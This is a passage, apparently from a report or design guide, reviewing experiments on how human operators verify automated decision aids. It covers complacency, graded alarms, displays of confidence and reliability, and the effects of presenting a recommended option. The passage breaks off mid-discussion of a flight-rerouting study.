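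People may also respond to stakes that exist only in the description of a task. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, showed 72 students a blurred grid of nine digits for one second and asked whether it contained a 3. An automated cue indicated whether it did. Students gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, and could give up 2 points to see the grid for another three seconds. In half of the design, the researchers described the task as cancer screening with an alarm system that gave red and green cues. In the other half, they kept the points the same but described the task as sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid that gave dark and light blue cues.

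Changing a wrong answer to a right one was worth 20 points. Someone relying entirely on a cue that was right 80% of the time would gain an average of 0.20 × 20 = 4 points from a perfect re-check, so a re-check would be worthwhile if it caught at least half of the errors. With a cue that was right 60% of the time, a perfect re-check would gain 8 points on average, so catching a quarter of the errors would be enough. Each student's first glimpse of the grid would change these figures, but students should still have re-checked more often when the cue was less reliable, and the story about cancer should have made no difference.

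Students re-checked more when they thought of the task as cancer screening, but only with the system prone to false alarms. The abstract, however, suggests an increase with all three systems. Students also re-checked "no target" cues more than "target" cues, even when the two were equally reliable. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people especially dislike missing something critical, in which case the students were weighing losses that the points didn't include.

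There is less evidence that the students followed the other part of the rule by adjusting their checking to the chance of error. The three systems made errors of different kinds at different rates, but the overall frequency of re-checking didn't differ significantly between them. The students also didn't significantly concentrate their re-checks on the less reliable type of cue. With 72 students split among six groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the story and the type of cue had clearer effects than the actual error rates.

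*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews other evidence that perceived importance matters. In one experiment, people used an aid more in visual searches labelled as difficult, whether or not the searches were difficult. When those searches also carried higher rewards, people relied more on themselves. Simulated danger can have a similar effect. In virtual reality, people check a ready-made diagnosis more when a mistake could lead to a long virtual fall.

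A label such as "high stakes" on a display could therefore lead operators to check more. The label would help only if it marked cases where checking has a good chance of preventing a loss.

### How the effort of checking matters

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured how thoroughly people checked diagnoses that took different amounts of work to verify. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault. Students could verify the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds. They had other tasks at the same time. The researchers had warned them that the aid could be wrong and told them to check its diagnoses.

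Students made 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults, which took two readings to check fully. They made 93.1% for faults that needed three or four readings, and 91.1% for the most complex faults, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch what happened. Students whose aid would carry out the whole repair once they confirmed the diagnosis cut back most on these complex checks. They usually opened the readings but left out the interventions.

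The drops are small, but they are in the direction the rule predicts. They might have been larger without the instruction to check, or among people who had done the job for a year.

Over the three sessions with the aid, students also opened fewer readings that were useful but not essential, while still making about 93.5% of the essential checks. Total clicks alone would have suggested a worrying decline in checking, but most of the checks students dropped were redundant.

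### The theory of where people look

These rules are part of an older theory of how people divide their attention. In the 1950s and 1960s, John Senders studied people watching several instruments at once and argued that they needed to look more often at the ones that changed faster, because those readings went out of date sooner. Neville Moray and others extended this approach to supervisors of automated plants, for whom each look also takes attention away from something else. Christopher Wickens and colleagues later built a model in which four things govern where people look: how much a display stands out, how much effort it takes to reach, how likely it is to show something new, and how valuable that information would be. The last three correspond roughly to the effort of checking, the chance of finding an error, and the loss that finding it would prevent.

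The theory adds time to the verification rule. Suppose a dispatcher has just confirmed the weather at Cheyenne, and there is a 1% chance each minute that it will change enough to make the recommendation wrong. With the earlier figures, checking again becomes worthwhile once the accumulated chance of such a change passes 6.25%, which takes between six and seven minutes. If the weather were ten times as stable, the dispatcher could wait about an hour before checking again.

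An operator can therefore miss a failure even when checking as often as they should. For example, the weather may turn one minute after a well-timed check. Investigators who know when it turned will see that a check at the right moment would have prevented the accident, but the operator could not have known when that was.

### Complacency or sensible economy?

Researchers call it *complacency* when people monitor or check automation too little because it seems to be working well. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and found complacency in experts as well as novices. It appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and simple practice doesn't remove it. But busy operators have less time for each check, so under the rule they should check less. Evidence that they check less therefore doesn't show that they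 check too little.

Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection in 2000. They argued that calling operators complacent blames them for missing signals, when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often an ideal operator would look and then show that real operators look less often.

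The earlier numbers show why judging operators in hindsight can be unfair. If 4 of 100 recommendations are wrong, checking all 100 costs 500 units and prevents an average loss of 320. An operator who never checks therefore ends up 180 units better off on average than one who checks everything, even after following all four wrong recommendations. But after each of those four errors, an investigator could truthfully report that a check costing 5 units would probably have prevented a loss of 100.

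*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempted the comparison that Moray called for. It calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and applied the result to earlier data. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient with time, when growing complacency should have made them less efficient. In this model, the best sampling pattern was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the simple rule a lower chance of error makes a check less valuable. Whether someone counts as complacent can therefore depend on the model of ideal behaviour.

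Manzey's group also tried to meet Moray's demand, by working out which readings a student needed to verify each diagnosis, but their standard was a complete check every time. They paid every student €70 regardless of performance. With no penalty for mistakes and no charge for checks, nobody can say whether the students, who made 93.5% of the essential checks, checked too little. Their clear instructions to check are a reason to count omissions as lapses, but not to call them irrational.

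The experiment's stronger evidence comes from a false diagnosis that the aid gave after 18 correct ones. Of the 42 students using an aid, 18 accepted the false diagnosis, while only one of the 14 working without an aid got the same fault wrong. Of the 18 students who accepted it, 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid.

Students who rejected the false diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading. Those who accepted it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues conclude that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in. Under the rule, they put in the effort of a check but had a low chance of catching anything. Even if all 24 students who rejected the diagnosis had checked completely, complete checks would have caught the error only 24 times in 35, or 69%. Moray's defence of sparse sampling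 doesn't cover this failure, because no efficient strategy includes opening a reading and not taking it in.

A second experiment tested whether experience of failure helps. The 88 students used the most automated aid, which gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a false one at the end. Half the students had also received a false diagnosis at the start.

| Students who accepted the final false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
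|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

One early failure cut acceptance of the final false diagnosis from 20.5% to 4.5%, a statistically significant difference. The number of correct diagnoses in between had no significant effect. Checking also did not appear to decline over long runs of correct diagnoses. Students who had not seen a failure made about 92% of the essential checks throughout, and those who had seen one made about 97%. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and then recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses, while checking stayed high.

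Of the 11 students who accepted the final false diagnosis, 6 had left their checks incomplete. Another 4 had opened everything but couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Only one had noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

These results suggest that operators don't quickly start neglecting their checks, but as Manzey and colleagues acknowledge, a few hours in a laboratory can't show what happens after years of working with a reliable aid. The benefit of early failures may also be narrow. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 24 people used an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced missed alarms in training became less complacent about alarms than those who had only been told that failures might occur. However, they were no less complacent about diagnoses and no less likely to follow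 a false one. They seem to have learned that the aid could miss a fault, but not that it could also misdiagnose one.

### Why experience is a poor guide to rare errors

To use the expected-value rules, operators need to know how often the system is wrong, and they often don't. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which three groups used the same system, which was right 75% of the time. The researchers told one group that it was right 60% of the time, another 75% and the third 90%. Only the group told 90% estimated its reliability fairly accurately, and the other two underestimated it. Noticeable errors can make people underrate a system, even when they have heard the true figure.

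Rare errors create the opposite danger, because an operator may never have seen one. After 20 correct recommendations in a row, a true error rate of up to about 14% is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming that errors occur at random and at a steady rate. To rule out a rate above the 6.25% break-even point, the dispatcher would need to see about 47 correct recommendations in a row. If following wrong advice caused a loss of 10,000 units instead of 100, the break-even rate would fall to one error in 1,600, and ruling out a higher rate would take about 4,800 correct recommendations in a row. Few operators will see that many cases with one version of a system.

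Most of an operator's experience with a system isn't evidence that it is reliable, because a recommendation accepted unchecked counts as evidence only if the outcome would have exposed a mistake. An aircraft that lands safely at Cheyenne doesn't prove that Cheyenne was the best choice. A patient wrongly sent home may go to another hospital when the illness returns, so the first hospital may never learn of the mistake. An operator who stops checking also stops finding errors, and the lack of known errors then looks like a reason not to check. They can therefore trust a system mistakenly for years, even if they apply the rule perfectly to the evidence they have.

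An organization can better judge how much checking a case deserves by pooling cases and verifying a random sample, including cases that look safe. Each check may not be worth the effort for that case alone, but together the checks estimate the error rate that all the other decisions depend on. The people checking the sample need a way to find the right answer without relying on the system's own data. Otherwise, they will miss any mistakes that come from that data.

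A single average error rate is also less useful than separate rates for different conditions. Suppose 4% of the planner's recommendations are wrong on average, but 22% are wrong when its weather report is old and 2% when it is fresh, and one report in ten is old. A dispatcher who knows only the average should verify nothing. One who can see the age of the report should verify the ten old cases in every hundred. Each check saves an average of 0.22 × 0.8 × 100 = 17.6 units and uses 5, for a net gain of 126 units per hundred cases. The whole gain comes from knowing where errors are likely, since the planner's accuracy has not changed.

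People may struggle to tell reliable suggestions from unreliable ones on their own. Zhang and colleagues had students sort shapes with help from automated suggestions. When suggestions of different reliability were mixed together instead of given in separate sessions, reliability had less effect on the students' performance. A dispatcher who receives good and poor recommendations in the same window is in much the same position, unless the window marks the doubtful ones.

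## Choosing how to show the risk level and the system's confidence

Designers can mark doubtful cases with bands, percentages, colours or a statement of confidence. In experiments, these markings help most when they separate cases that an operator should treat differently, and add little otherwise. The choice between words and numbers seems to matter less than which probability they stand for.

### What an alarm means when the event is rare

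Suppose a system screens for a threat present in one case in a hundred. It raises an alarm for 90% of the threats (its *hit rate*) and 5% of the harmless cases (its *false alarm rate*). In 10,000 cases, it would raise alarms for 90 of the 100 threats and 495 of the 9,900 harmless cases. Of those 585 alarms, 90 (about 15%) would be real.

This 15% is the alarm's *positive predictive value*, the chance that an alarm is real. It depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of cases that are threats. With the same hit and false alarm rates, 67% of alarms would be real if one case in ten were a threat, but only 2% if one in a thousand were. A hospital that buys a system because of its record elsewhere may therefore find that far more of its alarms are false than it expected, even if the software works just as well.

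A plain alarm doesn't help the operator tell which 90 of the 585 alarms are real. In 1988, Sorkin and colleagues proposed the *likelihood alarm*, which has several levels to show how likely the event is. Many systems already calculate a score for each case and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold, so the designer only has to add a second, stricter threshold. Suppose 64 of the threats and 50 of the harmless cases pass it.

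| | Cases | Threats among them | Chance of a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red alarm | 114 | 64 | 56% |
| Amber alarm | 471 | 26 | 5.5% |
| No alarm | 9,415 | 10 | 0.1% |

The system catches no more threats than before, but the operator now knows that most red alarms are real and nearly all amber ones are false.

### Where to set the thresholds

How the operator should respond to each band depends on the stakes. Suppose a missed threat costs 100 units, and investigating a case costs 5 units and reveals a real threat 80% of the time. Investigating is then worthwhile if the chance of a threat is above 5 ÷ (0.8 × 100) = 6.25%. The chance is far above this for red alarms and just below it for amber alarms. An operator who investigates only red alarms saves 64 × 80 − 114 × 5 = 4,550 units, while one who investigates all 585 alarms saves 4,275.

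The gain is small, and the operator who skips amber alarms misses about 21 threats that the other operator would have caught. If a missed threat counted as a loss of 1,000 units, the break-even chance would fall to about 0.6%. Alarms in both bands would then be worth checking, and the colours would only show which to check first.

A better threshold could help more than an extra band. If the scores of threats and of harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width, the chance of a threat within the amber band rises from about 2% at the bottom to about 21% at the top. Many cases in the band are therefore well worth checking, even though the average chance is only 5.5%. A single threshold placed where the chance is 6.25% would give about 253 alarms, 79 of them real, and would save about 5,050 units. But the designer must know the stakes in advance to place it there. Several bands or a percentage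 let operators set their own cut-off if the stakes vary from case to case, or if they have more time on some days than others.

Designers usually set thresholds much lower than this kind of calculation suggests. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the fail-safe approach. The alarm sounds at the slightest deviation so that it misses as few critical events as possible. When operators start to ignore alarms that are mostly false, researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

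This reaction can defeat the purpose of the low threshold, because people can find more threats with a stricter system even though its hit rate is lower. If operators investigated a random half of the 585 alarms from the low-threshold system, they would look at only 45 threats, compared with 79 if they investigated all 253 alarms from the stricter one.

### How people respond to graded alarms

Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared how participants responded to plain and graded alarms while also working on another task. In the plain version, 43% of the alarms were real. The graded version split the same alerts into yellow warnings, of which 29% were real, and red alarms, of which 88% were real. Participants responded to about 70% of the plain alarms. With the graded version, they responded to 99% of the red alarms but only 31% of the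 yellow warnings.

Overall, participants responded to fewer of the graded alerts (47%), but they mostly skipped ones that were likely to be false. If people who couldn't check the alerts also couldn't tell real from false ones of the same colour, these rates imply that grading cut responses to false alerts from 70% to about 34%, and responses to real ones from 70% to about 64%. Grading made people more efficient, but those who couldn't check the alerts may have missed slightly more real ones.

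Wiczorek and Manzey found that participants made better decisions about alerts when they could check the underlying data, whether the alarms were plain or graded. However, only those with plain alarms did worse on their other task as a result. Performance was best when participants had both graded alarms and a way to check them.

In a later experiment, *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested whether more levels are better. They had 44 students play operators in a chemical plant. The students worked out orders for chemicals while an automated system tested 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. Each of the three versions of the system flagged 68 containers. Students had five seconds to decide whether to repair a flagged container and couldn't check it. The researchers had told them how often each signal was right.

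| Version | Signal | Chance of a fault | Students repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

("Three levels" and "four levels" include the green signal for a good container.)

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with the plain alarm, and fewer still with four, because they made fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults didn't differ significantly.

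A perfectly rational student would have gained nothing from the fourth level. Students lost two points for either a needless repair or a missed fault, so the best policy was to repair only when a fault was more likely than not. That policy leads to about 17 wrong decisions with either graded version. Real students did better with four levels because they came closer to the best policy. With three levels, they made a dozen repairs on yellow warnings that were usually false, and with four they almost stopped responding to yellow.

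Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that the students reduced the four levels to two, treating yellow like green and amber like red. If so, a plain alarm with its threshold between yellow and amber might have worked just as well. Someone who always followed that alarm would also have made about 17 errors. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a well-placed threshold than for many levels.

### Which percentage to show, and in what form

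A designer who displays a percentage must choose which one. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) compared three ways of describing a detector's accuracy. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a simulated swarm of drones level while looking for a person in images from the drones. An imperfect detector gave a spoken alert, "Danger", when it recognized someone. Participants couldn't see the steering display and the images at the same time, so every look at the images interrupted the steering.

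Du and colleagues showed one group how often the detector was right overall. A second group saw its predictive values, which are how often an alarm was real and how often silence meant that nobody was there. A third saw its hit rate and its *correct rejection rate*, the share of empty scenes for which it stayed silent. All three groups worked with a weaker and a better detector, for 50 rounds each. Participants had to calculate their group's type of figure from an example until they got it right.

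| Figures shown | Weaker detector | Silences left unchecked | Better detector | Silences left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 74% | 47% | 90% | 80% |
| Alarm real; silence correct | 54%; 92% | 84% | 78%; 97% | 91% |
| Hit rate; correct rejection rate | 87%; 69% | 38% | 93%; 89% | 60% |

With the weaker detector, silence was correct 92% of the time, but the third group saw 69%. They may have mistaken this for the chance that silence was correct and so checked more than they needed to. They couldn't work out the true chance from their figures without the base rate, which nobody had told them.

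The group that saw hit and correct rejection rates steered worse and had a lower combined score than the other two groups. The type of figure had no significant effect on trust, responses to alarms or how well people detected threats. Better figures therefore improved steering, because people interrupted it less.

Du and colleagues also treat the predictive values as targets, so they count leaving 84% of silences unchecked as close to the ideal of 92%. This standard is doubtful because participants couldn't know which 8 silences in 100 hid a person. Among silences that looked the same, either all were worth checking or none were. The combined scores are better evidence that predictive values help, although people who saw predictive values scored no higher than people who saw the overall figure.

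Vendors usually have hit and correct rejection rates (sensitivity and specificity in medicine), but a display should convert them to predictive values using the local base rate. Du and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people reason more accurately with counts than with probabilities. A label such as "amber: about 1 in 18 is real" may therefore work better than "5.5%", though Du and colleagues did not test counts.

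There is less evidence about words, numbers and graphics. Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson on telling friendly soldiers from enemies. Participants relied on the system more appropriately when the display showed its reliability together with the identification rather than separately, and when the display used a random mesh rather than a pie chart. In other experiments, Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether a pattern had more blue or more orange dots and gave them an aid that showed the strength of its evidence as a numerical rating, as odds such as 39:1 or as a percentage. None of these formats improved how well people used the aid.

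Words take less effort to read but can be misunderstood. One operator may take "probable" to mean 55% and another 85%. Giving each word a fixed range, as the US intelligence agencies do, helps only if operators know the ranges. Colours have the same weakness. In the chemical-plant experiment, each colour came with its own wording, such as "potentially too high" for yellow and "probably too high" for amber, so the results can't show whether people responded to the colour or the wording.

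A display can also combine a number, a colour and a graph. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, describes an assistant that NASA researchers built for pilots who each supervise four small drones over a wildfire. The assistant showed mission risk as a number from 0 to 100, coloured green below 50, yellow from 50 to 79 and red from 80, with a small graph of the last four minutes. It also began recommending actions when the risk reached 50. Ten pilots flew with and without it, and the researchers found no significant differences in performance, workload, trust or awareness of the situation, although there were signs that pilots preferred having it.

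The result gives little evidence about any one feature, because the study had so few pilots and tested the risk number, the recommendations and a chat window together. The scale also combined the risks of injury, losing a drone, finishing late and overloading the pilot, so a yellow 60 could mean a possible injury or a possible delay. Other scales should avoid this problem. The researchers call the scale an early effort and were working on a better definition.

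In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies of AI advice and concluded that confidence displays and statements of uncertainty still need systematic comparison. They want these comparisons to measure what people do, because in one study reliance fell less than trust after the system made errors. For now, designers choosing between a word, a number and a colour will mostly have to test the options on the intended users.

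### When showing confidence helps

Two experiments on system confidence seem to contradict each other. In one, reported in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator while a neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the network was overall. The other half also saw a graph of its confidence, updated throughout the flight.

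Pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were less inclined to follow wrong advice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found no such benefit. They had 131 students choose the better of two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, with 25 seconds for each choice. An aid recommended a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, it also labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers had told these students that the labels meant a 90% or 60% chance of being right, which matched the aid's actual accuracy. After each mission, students learned whether the aid and their own choice had been right.

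Students who saw the labels were no faster or more accurate than those who didn't, and they reported the same workload and no more trust in the aid. Yet they clearly used the labels. When the aid was only "somewhat confident", they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, took longer and found the work harder. They were not significantly better at telling right advice from wrong under either label. Half of the students' missions used a display that showed how the aid had reached its recommendation, but this didn't change how they responded to the labels.

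The results probably differ mainly because low confidence meant something different in each experiment. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that the icing system was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% when it was low. A pilot choosing between two responses could do well by rejecting low-confidence advice, and some pilots said they rejected it. If half the advice had been high-confidence and half low-confidence, a pilot who followed all of it would have been right 57% of the time, compared with 82% for a pilot who followed the high-confidence advice and did the opposite of the rest.

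In the vehicle experiment, advice with the lower label was still right more often than wrong, so someone who relied only on the label should have accepted all the advice. They would have scored 75%, the same as without labels. The labels could help only students who combined them with their own judgement, and even then only slightly. For example, a student might be right 77% of the time when right and wrong advice are equally common. In a standard signal-detection model, this student would score about 82% in this task without labels and 85% by using them perfectly. An experiment of this size could easily miss a benefit of two or three points.

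The labels could also have helped by showing students which missions deserved a closer look, but the students had only one task, so they could examine every mission closely anyway. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest that confidence matters more when people have other work, as participants did in the studies that found benefits from graded alarms. The drone experiment fits this idea, since better figures improved steering but not detection. The chemical-plant experiment fits it less well, because students made better decisions about alerts but did no better on their other task. That experiment does fit the first explanation, since the red and yellow signals in the three-level version were right 88% and 29% of the time, so they called for opposite responses.

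The first explanation therefore has more support, but the two experiments differed in other ways, including the participants' experience and the form of the display. An experiment that varied both the accuracy of low-confidence advice and the presence of a second task could show which explanation is right.

A buyer can apply the same reasoning to a product. The vendor should be able to show how often advice with each confidence label has been right in cases like the buyer's. If high-confidence advice has been right 90% of the time and low-confidence advice 25%, the labels should change what operators accept. If the figures are 90% and 60%, the labels are mainly useful for showing where checking is most worthwhile, which helps only if operators are short of time and have a good way to check. If the figures are 90% and 85%, the labels will rarely be worth the space on the display.

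The display should show confidence and the risk rating in separate places, because low confidence calls for verification, while a poor risk rating calls for exploration. The vehicle experiment didn't display a risk rating, so it can't show whether operators distinguish the two.

### Telling operators about false alarms

A system can also raise more false alarms without becoming less accurate. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people look for mines in sonar images with the help of a detector that put a box around anything suspicious. Half the images contained a mine. On its strict setting, the detector raised a false alarm on 12% of the empty images and missed 22% of the mines. On its lenient setting, it raised a false alarm on 24% of the empty images and missed 10% of the mines. It was right on 83% of images in both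 settings. Every participant used both settings, but the researchers told only half of them about the change.

In Knocton and colleagues' study, participants who didn't know about the change reported mines more readily when the detector raised more alarms. Those who knew about it kept nearly the same standard for reporting a mine throughout and trusted the detector more, but they were no better at telling mines from harmless objects.

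The detector itself gave little help. After practice, participants judged 84% of images correctly without it and 81 to 82% with it. With the detector on its lenient setting, they were significantly worse at telling mines from harmless objects than they had just been without it. Telling operators about false alarms can't make up for an aid that performs no better than they do.

The researchers' wording shows how hard it is to explain a false alarm rate. They told participants that the detector would raise a false alarm on 24% "of the trials", but it was actually 24% of the images without a mine, or 12% of all images. The statement also left out what share of alarms would be real. In the experiment, 79% of alarms on the lenient setting were real. If only one image in a hundred had contained a mine, about 4% of alarms would have been real at the same false alarm rate.

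Operators can also learn how good a system is from results. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort faulty products from good ones, with help from a system that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. The students' own accuracy fell between the two. Without feedback, students relied too little on the better system and had about as much confidence in themselves as in it. When the researchers told them after each decision whether they had been right, they relied on the better system more, trusted it more and sorted more accurately. But feedback didn't stop other students from relying on the worse system, which was less accurate than they were.

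This result suggests that operators can't be relied on to work out for themselves when a system isn't worth using, so the buyer has to compare the system with unaided operators before installing it.

### How operators misread bands and confidence labels

Operators may take a low band as permission not to look. In the four-level chemical-plant experiment, the yellow warnings covered about 6 of the 30 faults, and students responded to only one yellow warning in 34. They were right to ignore them, because a missed fault cost no more than a needless repair. In a plant where a missed fault cost five times as much, a repair would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault was above about 17%, and so even yellow warnings, at 18%, would deserve one. Nothing about the colour would tell operators that the stakes had changed. (Some caseworkers ignore mid-range scores for families in a similar way.)

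A designer should therefore decide what operators ought to do about each band before choosing its colour. If they should look at the items in a band, the screen can show an instruction such as "check before the end of the shift". If they should do nothing, the band has no purpose on an operator's screen, and the designer can merge it with the one below. Supervisors can still see the scores and have someone check a sample.

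A low-confidence label can have the opposite effect and lead operators to reject good advice. The pilots who always rejected low-confidence advice about icing were usually right, but they also rejected the quarter of it that was correct. The same habit would have made students' decisions worse in the vehicle experiment. On missions with "somewhat confident" advice, a student who always rejected it would have been right 40% of the time, while one who always accepted it would have been right 60% of the time. A label such as "right 6 times in 10" at least shows operators that the advice is better than a coin toss.

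The display can also state what the system is unsure about. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe studies in which the screen named a source of doubt, such as not knowing how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Combined with a more transparent display, such statements could lead people to accept correct advice more often. Operators have a better idea of what to check when the display names fog as the source of doubt than when it only shows "low confidence".

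High-confidence labels also carry a risk. In the vehicle experiment, about a fifth of the wrong recommendations were labelled "highly confident", and students rejected these less often than wrong recommendations with the lower label. Trusting a label that is right 90% of the time is reasonable, but it becomes dangerous when the system lacks an important fact, because its confidence may stay high. NASA's planner could have shown near-total confidence in its landing odds without any information about the sick passenger on board.

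## Presenting a recommended option beside its alternatives

Recommending an option changes how the operator looks for the best course of action. In experiments, people who see a recommendation usually decide faster and better as long as the system is mostly right. When the system is wrong, they often do worse than people with no help. Showing the alternatives may reduce this harm, but reading them takes time and is worthwhile only in some cases.

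### What naming one option does

When the planner names Cheyenne, the dispatcher starts from that option. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described *anchoring*, in which people start from the first figure or proposal they meet and adjust it too little. Experience doesn't seem to protect them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the prices swayed them as much as they swayed undergraduates. The agents mostly denied that the prices had influenced them, while the students admitted it.

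The recommendation also narrows the search. The dispatcher now asks whether anything is wrong with Cheyenne instead of where the aircraft should go, and can answer without looking at Pueblo. If the display gives reasons, they are usually reasons for Cheyenne, so the dispatcher must build the case for any other airport without that help.

A designer can make these effects stronger or weaker through the layout.

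| Layout | What the dispatcher sees |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | Weather, distance and landing odds for the airports in reach, in a neutral order |
| Advice on request | The same, with a button that asks the planner for its choice |
| One pick | "Divert to Cheyenne", with other airports a few clicks away |
| Ranked list | Cheyenne first, Pueblo second, Denver third |
| Comparison table | The same airports side by side, with a column for each thing that matters |

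The top row of a ranked list is a recommendation, even if the screen doesn't label it as one. The same is true of a comparison table sorted by the system's score.

### Recommendations against information alone

A cautious designer might drop the recommendation and show only the information behind it. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) tested this by asking participants to choose the best uncrewed vehicle for a mission. Earlier experiments on transparency had usually shown extra information together with a recommendation, so nobody could tell which had helped. In this study, every participant worked both with and without recommendations, and each of three groups saw a different amount of extra information (none, a medium amount or a lot). Both the recommendations and the information were sometimes inaccurate.

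With recommendations, participants made faster and more accurate decisions and found the system more usable, but they became worse at telling accurate system information from inaccurate information. Extra information also sped up decisions, lowered workload and raised trust, but it improved accuracy significantly only when accompanied by a recommendation.

The researchers conclude that people examined the information more closely when they had no recommendation to rely on. Oddly, this closer reading didn't lead to significantly better choices. Perhaps people could spot a doubtful figure but still struggled to combine all the figures into a choice, which a recommendation does for them. If so, removing the recommendation would make operators more careful but their decisions worse, at least while the system is right most of the time.

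The life-support simulation of Manzey and colleagues, where students diagnosed faults with or without an automated aid, allows an estimate of how often an aid must be right to improve overall accuracy. On ordinary faults, unaided students were right 91% of the time, and students given a correct diagnosis were right almost every time. On the one fault that the aid misdiagnosed, 93% of the unaided students were right, against 57% of the aided ones. A correct diagnosis therefore raised accuracy by about 9 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 36, so the aid must be right more than 80% of the time to improve accuracy overall. It was well above that, at 18 faults out of 19. The estimate is rough because it rests on a single misdiagnosis that came as a surprise, and because it treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If mistakes on the faults that the aid gets wrong did four times as much harm,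 the break-even point would rise to about 94%.

### How much of the decision the system takes over

Researchers use *degree of automation* to mean the share of a job that a system does. At a low degree, the system collects or interprets information. At a higher degree it chooses an action, and at the highest it carries the action out. Manzey and colleagues compared three aids that gave the same diagnosis but differed in what they did after that.

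| What the aid did | Average time to the correct repair order | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Named the fault | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Also listed the actions to take | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried them out once the student confirmed | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 |

Students with the most automated aid were significantly faster and spent less time verifying the diagnosis, although it was exactly the same one the other students were given. They also reported the largest fall in workload and kept up best with one of their side tasks. When all the students went back to working by hand, those who had used the other two aids controlled the oxygen supply better than at the start. Those who had used the most automated aid controlled it slightly worse, but their ability to diagnose faults did not decline.

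The last column of the table shows that the degree of automation made no significant difference to how many students followed the wrong diagnosis. This is surprising because it did make a difference in two earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues describe. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two aids for pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. One identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response. Both aids improved decisions when they were accurate but made pilots do worse than with no aid when they were inaccurate. The drop in performance from accurate to inaccurate was larger with the aid that recommended a response. Rovira and colleagues (2007) found the same pattern in command-and-control decisions, with the worst losses when the aid named one best option.

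The studies may not conflict. With groups of 14, a study could easily miss a moderate difference. The tasks also differed. In the life-support task, a diagnosis already picked out one of nine possible faults, and the repair followed almost automatically, so adding the list of actions left the student with no fewer options. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots still had to decide what to do once they knew where the ice was. On this reading, the damage from a wrong system depends on how many choices it removes, which may not match how sophisticated it looks on a vendor's chart.

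One experiment suggests the opposite. Lorenz and colleagues (2002), using an earlier version of the same simulation, tested an aid that went ahead with the repair unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. Operators with this aid spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses than those whose aid only advised. The fixed interval probably contributed, since confirming quickly saved them no time. But the two groups also worked under different time pressure, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

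### Suggestions that come before the operator's own ideas

The timing of a recommendation can matter as well as its content. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, compared three versions of a system that helps pilots reroute a flight around bad weather. Thirty airline pilots, ten per version, worked through the same four cases.

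With the first version, pilots sketched routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes for each. The second version also let pilots set the most turbulence and rain they would accept and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The third version also suggested a route without being asked, as soon as it detected a problem. It searched for a route with no turbulence or rain, limits the designers had chosen.

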